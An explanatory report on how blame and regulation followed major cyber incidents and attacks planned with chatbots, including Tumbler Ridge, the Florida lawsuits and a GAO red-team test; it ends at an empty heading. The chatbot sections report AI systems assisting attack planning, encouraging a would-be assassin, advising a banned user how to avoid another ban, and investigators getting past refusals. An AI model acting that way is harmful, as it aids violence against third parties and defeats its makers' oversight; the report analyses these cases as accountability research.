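| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main East Coast fuel pipeline shut for five days | DarkSide, a criminal group, after three days | The pipeline's operator | First mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines |

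### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment. It struck on 12 May 2017, and a security researcher stopped it that evening by activating a "kill switch" in its code. Wheeler and Alderdice estimate in *Cyber Collateral* that it cost up to $4 billion worldwide.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-known victims, although the attackers had not specifically targeted it. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts and infected 595 general practices, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). NHS England confirmed 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at more than 19,000.

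Estimates of the cost to the NHS are much less certain. The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the total at £92 million, of which £72 million is for computer support in the weeks after the attack. Officials calculated that figure from assumptions because nobody had collected the actual costs. The department also estimated £19 million in lost treatment by assuming that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records instead. They found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% and that the lost activity there was worth £5.9 million. They found no rise in deaths, but they counted only deaths in emergency departments and call mortality a crude measure of harm.

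Microsoft blamed governments within days of the attack. The attackers had used a tool stolen from the NSA, and Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. It urged governments to report software flaws to the maker instead of stockpiling them. It also said customers shared responsibility for updating their computers, since Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The flaw was in Microsoft's own Windows software, so the company had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

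In Britain, much of the criticism fell on the health authorities. Every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had issued urgent warnings in March and April. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The head of the National Audit Office said the department and the NHS needed to "get their act together". The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had already denied claims that he was at fault, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report*.

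The US government formally accused North Korea that December, as Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reported. At a White House briefing, a journalist asked the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, how much the NSA was to blame. "Not at all," he replied, arguing that the North Koreans had turned the flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. He accepted that the government needed to protect its tools better, and said that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, now supported him.

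Blaming North Korea gave the government and Microsoft a common enemy, but their quarrel may have ended for another reason. The White House had published its rules for handling software flaws a month earlier, and Bossert said that publishing them had addressed Smith's criticism. He said the government disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest secret for national security. A bill to write such a process into law had failed to pass Congress.

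Blaming North Korea for WannaCry did little to protect the British authorities from criticism. A British minister said he was fairly sure North Korea was responsible in the same week that the auditors published their criticism, and the government kept spending money to fix the NHS's security failings. It put £61 million into local computer security in 2017–18 and promised another £150 million over three years. The NHS also got newer Windows licences and a centre to watch for attacks. New regulations in May 2018 gave the Department of Health more power over trusts that neglected security, but WannaCry did not cause them, because they implemented a European directive from 2016.

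### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, attackers released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid, and it spread partly with the same stolen NSA tool as WannaCry. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

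Ukrainian police seized the servers of the company that made M.E.Doc and accused it of ignoring warnings about its security. In February 2018 Britain and then the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called the attack part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine, and DW reports that Britain's defence secretary accused Russia of "undermining democracy". In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers, whom Russia was unlikely to hand over.

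Whether Russia was responsible mattered greatly to insurers. The drug company Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its property policies. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) explains that its insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Most companies can use a foreign attacker as an excuse, but Merck could have had to bear the loss itself if the attack had been found to be an act of war.

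The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not apply but wanted the court to read "hostile" in the broadest possible sense (Claims Journal, 2024). In May 2023, three New Jersey judges refused, saying this would stretch the word "to its outer limit" (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The ruling let Merck pursue eight insurers for the $699 million still in dispute. The court based its decision on the wording of the policies, so it did not have to absolve Russia to find for Merck.

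The case never produced a final precedent because Merck's remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear their appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022, according to Commercial Risk's *Cyber war debate rumbles on as Merck settles with insurers*.

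From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required specialist cyber policies in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. These exclusions can leave the victim paying more of the cost when an attack is blamed on a government.

### SolarWinds

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, had unknowingly sent the infected updates to as many as 18,000 customers. The attackers used the code to spy on a much smaller number of them, including nine federal agencies. Nothing visibly broke, and the victims noticed nothing for months.

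In April 2021 the United States named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the attacker, imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. Russia denied responsibility.

SolarWinds was blamed even though it was also a victim. Members of Congress asked about the password "solarwinds123", which a researcher had found exposed online, and a former chief executive blamed an intern for it. Nobody has shown that the attackers used the password. The company later paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

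In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of hiding known security weaknesses. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case, including every claim about what the company had said after the attack. He let a claim proceed about an earlier statement on the company's website that described its security in flattering terms. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

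The legal pursuit of SolarWinds lasted almost five years and ended without a judgment against the company. A change of administration may have helped it, although the judge had already rejected most of the SEC's argument. But four other companies that the same attackers had broken into paid about $7 million in total in October 2024 over SEC allegations that they had played down the damage.

President Biden responded to the SolarWinds attack with an executive order in May 2021. It set security standards for companies that sell software to the federal government and created a board to investigate major incidents. The order required the board to investigate SolarWinds first, but the board never published a report on the attack, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

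### Colonial Pipeline

Biden signed that order five days after ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

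The FBI named DarkSide, a criminal group, on 10 May. Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it bore some responsibility because the criminals were in Russia. Some politicians then condemned the administration for treating the attack as a crime and insisted that it was terrorism (Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer, 2023, *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*).

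Colonial's own security also came under scrutiny. The attackers had got in with the password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. The chief executive had to defend the account's security and the ransom payment before Congress. A year later the federal pipeline safety regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, arguing that Colonial's poor preparation for restarting the pipeline by hand had made the shortages worse.

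The attack led quickly to binding rules. The TSA had overseen pipeline security for almost twenty years but relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks of the attack, it ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and in July it required specific protections. Operators complained that the second order was too rigid, so in 2022 the agency set goals and gave companies more choice in how to meet them. It has renewed the orders repeatedly and in November 2024 proposed a permanent rule.

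Rules for the custodians of the attacked systems may have been more attractive because the attackers were out of reach. American courts had no practical power over North Korea, Russia or DarkSide, so punishment consisted mainly of charges and sanctions. Regulators could at least tell a hospital or pipeline company to improve its passwords. Negligence also mattered, since officials could point to evidence of poor security in most of these cases.

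### What people call cyberterrorism

Calling an attack terrorism can increase fear and give the government wider powers. In August 2020, four months before FireEye discovered the SolarWinds attack, Shandler and colleagues tested what makes people use the word. They recruited 3,036 people online in the United States, Britain and Israel, who each read seven short descriptions of incidents and decided whether each was cyberterrorism.

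This was a conjoint experiment, in which a computer builds each description by choosing at random from several lists, here of attackers, methods, motives, outcomes and targets. Because these features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the answer, averaged over the others.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in share calling it cyberterrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown attacker | A foreign country | −8.7 points |
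| Individual hacker | A foreign country | −7.3 |
| Hackers with ties to a foreign government | A foreign country | +3.8 |
| Aim of overthrowing the government | Revenge | +6.7 |
| Unknown motive | Revenge | −3.1 |
| Theft and release of sensitive data | No damage | +9.0 |
| Major explosion | No damage | +5.4 |
| Theft of millions of dollars | No damage | +3.1 |
| Shopping mall as target | A military facility | −9.6 |

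Wording had the largest effect. Respondents were 12.7 points less likely to choose cyberterrorism when the description mentioned an "attack" instead of a "cyberattack", which is hardly surprising because the question was about *cyber*terrorism. More surprisingly, releasing private data had a larger effect than a major explosion, and respondents classed attacks on soldiers as terrorism more often than attacks on shoppers.

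People in the three countries gave broadly similar answers, with some differences in degree. Replacing a foreign country with an individual hacker lowered the share by 11.7 points in Israel and 7.0 in Britain. In the United States the drop was only 3.4 points, too small to rule out chance.

These results suggest that people should be more likely to see an attack as terrorism when a government is named as the attacker, and less likely when the attacker is unknown. Earlier researchers had disagreed about this, because some expected an unknown attacker to be more frightening. The experiment does not refute them, since people may fear an unknown attacker without calling him a terrorist.

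Shandler and colleagues did not ask who was at fault either. Researchers could test how attribution affects blame by describing the same break-in and poor security to everyone, naming a foreign government as the attacker to only some participants, and asking all of them how responsible the hacked company was. The evidence from real cases is mixed. Bossert used North Korea's guilt to defend the NSA, but the SEC sued SolarWinds two and a half years after the government had blamed Russia. People might more readily excuse a company hacked by a foreign intelligence service than one hacked by a teenager.

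### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from attack. The update made Falcon try to read a twenty-first item of data when only twenty existed. This crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly, more than the highest estimate for WannaCry given above.

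The chief executive said that day that it was not a cyberattack, and the company took the blame. One of its executives apologised to Congress in September. The company's share price fell by about a third in the following weeks but recovered within a year.

The companies involved in the CrowdStrike outage blamed one another even though there was no attacker. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, said it had lost $500 million and sued CrowdStrike for gross negligence. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta's own systems had made it recover more slowly than its rivals. Microsoft also said that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission obliged it to give other companies' security programs deep access to Windows.

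In both the SolarWinds attack and the CrowdStrike outage, the harm arrived in a routine update from a trusted supplier. The US government responded to the attack by imposing sanctions on Russia, setting standards for suppliers and taking SolarWinds to court. Most of the changes after the CrowdStrike accident came from the companies. CrowdStrike began testing updates on small groups of computers first and let customers delay them. Microsoft started redesigning Windows so that security programs could run outside its core, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole machine. The outage led to no American rules comparable to those for pipelines.

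The government may have done more after SolarWinds than after the CrowdStrike outage because SolarWinds was a deliberate attack, but the difference in victims may also explain it. Russian spies had broken into federal agencies, while the worst of the CrowdStrike outage fell on private companies that could sue. CrowdStrike also knew the cause and withdrew the update within 78 minutes, whereas investigators needed months to work out what the spies had reached through SolarWinds.

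### Why networked computing escaped blame

After each attack, people demanded better passwords, faster repairs or tougher action against foreign governments. Few asked whether hospitals and pipelines should depend on connected computers at all. The CrowdStrike outage had no attacker, yet it did not turn people against the technology either, so anger at attackers may not explain why few people questioned this dependence.

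Dependence on computers is a better explanation. The NHS hospitals that lost their computers went back to pen and paper, which was a poor substitute. A government can still restrict internet access. Singapore cut most civil servants' work computers off from the internet in 2017, and temporarily did the same in its public hospitals after hackers stole 1.5 million patients' details in 2018. But even those computers stayed connected to internal networks. Dependence also does not explain why governments did not regulate software design as strictly as they regulate cars and medicines, which people depend on too.

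It also matters whether officials can restrict a single product. On the day the SolarWinds attack became public, American officials ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. In 2017 the government removed the Russian company Kaspersky's software from its networks because it feared the company could pass information to Moscow. Agencies could replace either program. WannaCry also exploited a single product, Windows, but most of the world's office computers ran it, and Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

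The lack of visible deaths is a weaker explanation than it seems. Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet it turned many Americans against new reactors. One cyberattack did contribute to a death. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The British government has since proposed extending security duties to more suppliers, which again puts the burden on custodians. However, a single death that emerged a year later is weak evidence of how people would react to hundreds of deaths in one night.

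Most people use a computer every day and have seen one crash, so they learn little about computers from another failure, just as they learn little about railways from a train wreck. Few people had such experience of nuclear reactors in 1979. This habituation may have dulled concern about computer technology, but it did not make people indifferent to attackers. Shandler and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from early 2021 in which Americans ranked cyberterrorism first among eleven threats to the country, ahead of nuclear weapons in Iran.

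## Attacks planned with chatbots and who was held responsible

After each of the four cyberattacks, critics asked whether a company or agency had secured its systems. When someone plans an attack with a chatbot, critics can also ask what the chatbot's maker knew, because the attacker may have told the chatbot what they intended to do. Few officials pursued that question until February 2026, when a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed eight people. The public then learned that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had banned the shooter eight months before the shooting.

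### Five attacks before Tumbler Ridge

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In July 2023 prosecutors told the court that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he called Sarai, and that some of its replies had encouraged him. That October a judge sentenced him to nine years for treason and other offences. The case was mainly about Chail's mental illness and his wish to avenge a British massacre of Indians in 1919, though the chatbot made headlines. He had tried to get a job near the royal family before he started using the app, so the chatbot probably strengthened an intention he already had.

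| Attack | Reported role of AI | When that role drew notice | Main focus of officials and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Encouragement from a companion chatbot | July 2023, in court | The attacker |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Research on explosives and tactics | Six days later, from police | The attacker, with some attention to ChatGPT |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Alleged advice on carrying out the shooting | April 2026, when the state investigated | The attacker, then OpenAI |
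| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Research on explosives | Within three weeks, from prosecutors | The attacker and an alleged accomplice |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Alleged help with a manifesto and a plan | By March 2026, in research on chatbots | The attacker and online communities |

A soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, used ChatGPT to look for guidance before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, as *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'* on the Croatian news site tportal recounts. The local sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had supplied publicly available information and had warned against harmful acts. Most coverage dealt with Livelsberger's state of mind and his choice of a Tesla and a Trump hotel.

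The Palm Springs bomber died when he attacked a fertility clinic. Prosecutors mentioned that he had used an AI chat program when they charged another man with supplying ammonium nitrate. Reports focused on the two men's belief that people should not have children.

A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Pirkkala. EU officials treat the stabbing as an example of young people seeking status in violent online communities, according to The Korea Times' *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026).

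In four of these five cases, the attacker killed only himself or nobody. The low death toll may explain why chatbot makers escaped much of the blame, and nobody had shown that a company knew about any of the plans in advance.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the town's secondary school, and shot herself after police arrived.

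The public heard nothing about ChatGPT for 11 days. Then, according to Mother Jones, The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had closed one of Van Rootselaar's accounts in June 2025 because she had used it to discuss gun violence scenarios. Some employees had urged the company to tell the authorities, but it decided not to. OpenAI acknowledged in an open letter to the Canadian government that she had also used a second account, which it said it had found only after police identified her.

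OpenAI has kept the chats from the public, but Mother Jones obtained some of them. It reports that Van Rootselaar switched to the second account soon after the ban, discussed firearms and mass shootings there until the month of the attack, and received advice from ChatGPT on avoiding another ban. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. No court has tested the magazine's findings.

OpenAI said it had not reported the first account because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under guidelines it adopted after June 2025. That statement does not make clear whether it adopted them before or after the shooting.

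British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the allegations as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repetition. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to show provincial officials the chats, but the police told Global News that every company had complied with their requests for information. Both statements can be true, because the police have legal powers that a provincial government doesn't have when it sues a company.

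Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI separately in California. The company has asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where damages would probably be much smaller. Sharma gave a different reason for suing in California, saying that California is where OpenAI decided not to report.

Sharma also asked the Canadian government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held responsible for crimes that their technology helps people commit. An earlier Canadian law, in force since 2004, widened the criminal liability of organisations in response to an accident, the 1992 explosion at the Westray coal mine, which killed 26 miners.

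In October the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, of Washington State, on allegations that he conspired with Van Rootselaar and gave her advice and money in the six months before the shooting. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. The two talked daily on Discord, a messaging platform. Mother Jones notes that the court documents about Bryant do not mention ChatGPT.

### Why prior knowledge moved the blame

Van Rootselaar was dead, so the courts could not punish her. That may have pushed attention towards OpenAI, much as attention in the Tylenol case may have turned to the packaging because the poisoner was unknown. But the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers also died, and no comparable campaign followed against the makers of the chatbots they had used.

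Tumbler Ridge differed because OpenAI had identified the danger, discussed it and decided against a simple precaution. The province asserts in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". This fits Burns and colleagues' finding about perceived incompetence. The higher death toll and the victims' ages would also have increased anger, so OpenAI's prior knowledge cannot explain all of the difference in anger.

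The accusation that OpenAI failed to warn the police does not depend on whether ChatGPT gave useful advice. The families could make the same complaint if ChatGPT had refused every question about weapons, provided OpenAI had read the messages and recognised a threat. They could also make it against a social network or a telephone helpline. This accusation concerns the judgement of the organisation that holds the messages, and AI matters mainly because people confide in chatbots.

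It is less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from a third person. In one exception, California's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and the messages that led to Van Rootselaar's ban may not have identified any victim. But OpenAI had staff who reviewed such messages, and it could close accounts, so it had more knowledge and control than a bystander.

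Even if OpenAI had a duty to warn, the province would have to show that a warning would have helped. In the *Tarasoff* case, the therapist called the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later. In Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the police would have had more time but less evidence that an attack was imminent.

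Reporting more users would also send police after more people who were not planning attacks. As a hypothetical example, if a company reported 10,000 accounts a year and ten belonged to future attackers, the other 9,990 reports would be about people who would not have attacked anyone. Many of them would be writing fiction or describing their own distress. Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Reporting on some scale is clearly possible, though. Meta said it contacted police around the world more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, tportal reports.

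### Florida's case against OpenAI

The shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed two people. A year later, in April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI in connection with the shooting, and within two weeks he made the investigation a criminal one. Prosecutors had by then read the chat logs of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, according to Legal Newsline's *Florida accuses OpenAI, CEO of deceptive practices*.

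On 1 June Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman. WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first by an American state. Police say Ikner consulted ChatGPT about weapons and where to attack. OpenAI said in response that the chatbot had given "factual responses to questions" with information widely available online and had not encouraged anything harmful or illegal.

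That defence addresses the claim that ChatGPT supplied dangerous knowledge, but not the claim that a company should notice when one user's questions together indicate a plan. Uthmeier wants OpenAI to alert the police in such cases and to give parents more control.

The Florida complaint covers much more than the shooting. Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) lists ten counts:

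- four of deceptive and unfair trade practices
- two of negligence
- two under product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm from a defective product
- one of fraudulent misrepresentation
- one of causing a public nuisance.

The state included the act of violence in a broader complaint about ChatGPT as a consumer product. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive decline, and objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong.

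The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the shooting, filed a federal case before the state sued. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to Sutton (2026), *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

Florida's accusations, as reported, do not depend on OpenAI having banned Ikner or discussed him before the attack, so the company that runs a chatbot can be blamed without having had prior knowledge. The timing suggests that Tumbler Ridge made officials more willing to re-examine an older attack. But prosecutors had also seen the chat logs, and lawsuits over suicides had already made OpenAI a target, so either could explain the delay.

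In late September, Uthmeier asked the judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). He made the request within the June case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Of all the demands in these lawsuits, this one comes closest to treating AI itself as the danger. But it came 17 months after the shooting, so other events may have prompted it.

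### The GAO's test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, secretly tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the audit. The test harmed nobody, but it put the subject before Congress that November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to plan a bombing meant to kill many people and two to plan an attack on the electricity grid.

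All four chatbots refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, but investigators got around these and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts and visiting sites, the GAO judged the plans "largely viable". The plans still contained mistakes, such as inaccurate maps and an event on the wrong date, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

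The GAO tried each chatbot on only one scenario, so the results cannot be used to rank them or to estimate how often an ordinary user would succeed. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'. The GAO replied that its methodology explained this and that ChatGPT had ultimately given information an attacker could use.

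The companies also said the findings were out of date. OpenAI gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. It reported more refusals and safer answers, though nobody outside the company checked these results. Google said the GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content, according to WHDH's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

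Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, attributed the danger to both the users and the companies. He told Cybernews, in *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, that "this isn't AI coming for us" but people finding it easier to harm one another. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that he also said the products were "not fully in the control of the companies". The second remark supports tighter controls on chatbots even if people carry out every attack.

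Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI. An alarming demonstration prompted political action without an attack, as the H5N1 experiments had. The recent shootings may have made the GAO's findings more credible, but Hassan had requested the audit before Tumbler Ridge.

### Did the chatbot make a difference?

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), published by the terrorism research centre ICCT, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It analyses twelve plots in which people used chatbots. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism uses a wider count and finds 30 cases with over 70 deaths, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

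Neither total measures how many attacks AI made possible. Researchers can count a case only if somebody discloses that the attacker used a chatbot, and even then the attack might have succeeded without it. Tech Against Terrorism includes the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, but says one of the plotters did his research with both ChatGPT and YouTube.

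Anthropic likewise questioned whether AI had given the investigators in the GAO test any advantage over ordinary web searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the audit. Researchers could run one by randomly giving testers either a chatbot or only a search engine, then having experts judge the plans without knowing who wrote them.

Other tests give some reason to think that chatbots can provide help that an ordinary search would not. Tech Against Terrorism looked for this kind of help by putting almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, and about a third of the answers contained usable material. In another test, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots, which assisted with violence in three quarters of cases on average. OpenAI called the method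 flawed and misleading, and Google said the researchers had used an older model. Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that such answers are unavoidable.

Evidence from terrorists themselves is limited. Antonia Jülich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions had set up AI units and used chatbots to plan attacks and maintain weapons. One faction also used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film, and 18 fighters died in training.

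Sceptics argue that chatbots mostly make existing knowledge easier to find. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower barriers for planning and propaganda rather than transform terrorism overnight. The cases described here support that view, since the attackers used guns, knives, a crossbow and homemade bombs, all of which long predate chatbots.

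Comparing a chatbot with a search engine overlooks the encouragement a chatbot can give. It can express admiration for a would-be assassin or keep a lonely teenager company for months. Chail's case provides some evidence that such encouragement matters, but he was seriously ill and already wanted to kill the Queen. None of the cases shows that a chatbot turned a peaceful person into an attacker.

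Chatbots may also make attackers easier to catch. A long conversation may reveal a motive, a target and a date, while search terms can be ambiguous. OpenAI's staff noticed Van Rootselaar eight months before she killed anyone, so her use of the chatbot created a chance to prevent the killings, even if it also helped her.

### Reporting users, fixing products or restraining AI

Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about gun violence in a letter sent on 3 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want chatbots to withhold information that could facilitate shootings and to switch to a crisis protocol when a user combines an interest in guns with violent or suicidal intent. They also want staff to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to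 the police or mental health teams, and companies to publish and audit their firearm policies.

The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users say they plan to harm others. OpenAI has said it would now report an account like Van Rootselaar's, which is consistent with the complaint because a company can report some of these users without committing to report all of them.

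The prosecutors wrote a day after the Supreme Court heard a challenge to state bans on semi-automatic firearms. Given the obstacles to gun control in the United States, officials may find it easier to seek limits on what a chatbot says about guns than on guns. AI companies are powerful too, but they would lose few legitimate customers under a rule against helping with shootings.

| Response | Status in early December 2026 | What it concerns |
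|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new guidelines | Company policy | Reporting of users |
| British Columbia's lawsuit | Filed in September | Reporting and product liability |
| British Columbia's Criminal Code request | Sent to the federal government | Criminal liability of AI companies |
| Florida's lawsuit | Filed in June | Product liability, negligence and consumer protection |
| Florida's request to halt new models | Filed in September | AI development at OpenAI |
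| The prosecutors' letters | Requests to companies | Product design and reporting |
| Senate hearing | Planned for early 2027 | AI risk in general |

The only completed change in the table is a company rule about reporting users. Legislation has been harder to pass. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted a law that would give parents information about their children's use of chatbots, and the state senate approved it. The state house resisted because its speaker preferred to leave AI policy to President Trump, WGCU reports.

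California passed a law in October 2025 requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law followed suicides rather than attacks. When a user harms only himself, there is no other victim to warn and no attacker to pursue, so critics look mainly at how the chatbot behaved. After a shooting, they can also demand that the company identify dangerous users, a measure that would leave the chatbot itself largely unchanged.

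Sharma said the Tumbler Ridge case showed the need for "strong national safeguards" on AI and online platforms (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). Her lawsuit is narrower than this call for general rules, because it depends on OpenAI having known about a particular user.

Reporting rules cannot protect against models that nobody supervises. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open models, which anyone can download, with their safeguards removed. The models complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests. If an attacker runs such a model on their own computer, no company can read the conversation, close the account or call the police.

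## Whether a foreign state's AI-enabled attack feeds rivalry or safety concern

The Tumbler Ridge shooter was already dead when the public learned about her ChatGPT account, and much of the anger turned towards OpenAI. After an attack by a foreign government, people would still have a powerful enemy to blame. Such an attack could start a race to build stronger AI or persuade governments to make AI safer.

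### Why an attack might feed rivalry

The argument that an attack feeds rivalry has four premises:

1. Once somebody names a foreign attacker, that country becomes the object of concern.
2. People rally behind their own government.
3. They want their country to become stronger, in this case by building better AI.
4. Limits on the country's own AI developers then look like weakness.

September 11 fits the first three premises. President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks, and the government spent trillions of dollars fighting terrorists abroad. The third premise may hold without a foreign enemy. After the anthrax letters, the United States paid for far more research on dangerous pathogens, although the FBI already suspected a loner inside the country.

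The argument is more plausible for AI than for aircraft, because a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. A country that holds back its own developers may therefore weaken its defences.

The second and fourth premises are weaker. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, some politicians condemned the administration's response instead of supporting it. Some kinds of restraint also put a country at little disadvantage. Making a company watch for hackers among its customers would hardly slow its research, whereas stopping it from training new models would slow it.

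### Why an attack might make AI safer

Rivals sometimes cooperate against a danger that threatens both. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline reduced one danger, but the rivalry continued, and both countries kept building nuclear weapons.

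The hotline is a poor precedent for an attack by one state on another. Neither leader in 1962 wanted a war caused by a misunderstanding, but a government that uses AI to spy on a rival wants the operation to succeed. Accidents, criminals and terrorists are more likely to threaten both countries at once.

An attack could also lead to safety rules without any agreement between rival states. If foreign hackers use an American company's model, American politicians can ask why the company's safeguards failed, much as critics asked how the NSA had lost the hacking tool used in WannaCry.

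### The GTG-1002 campaign

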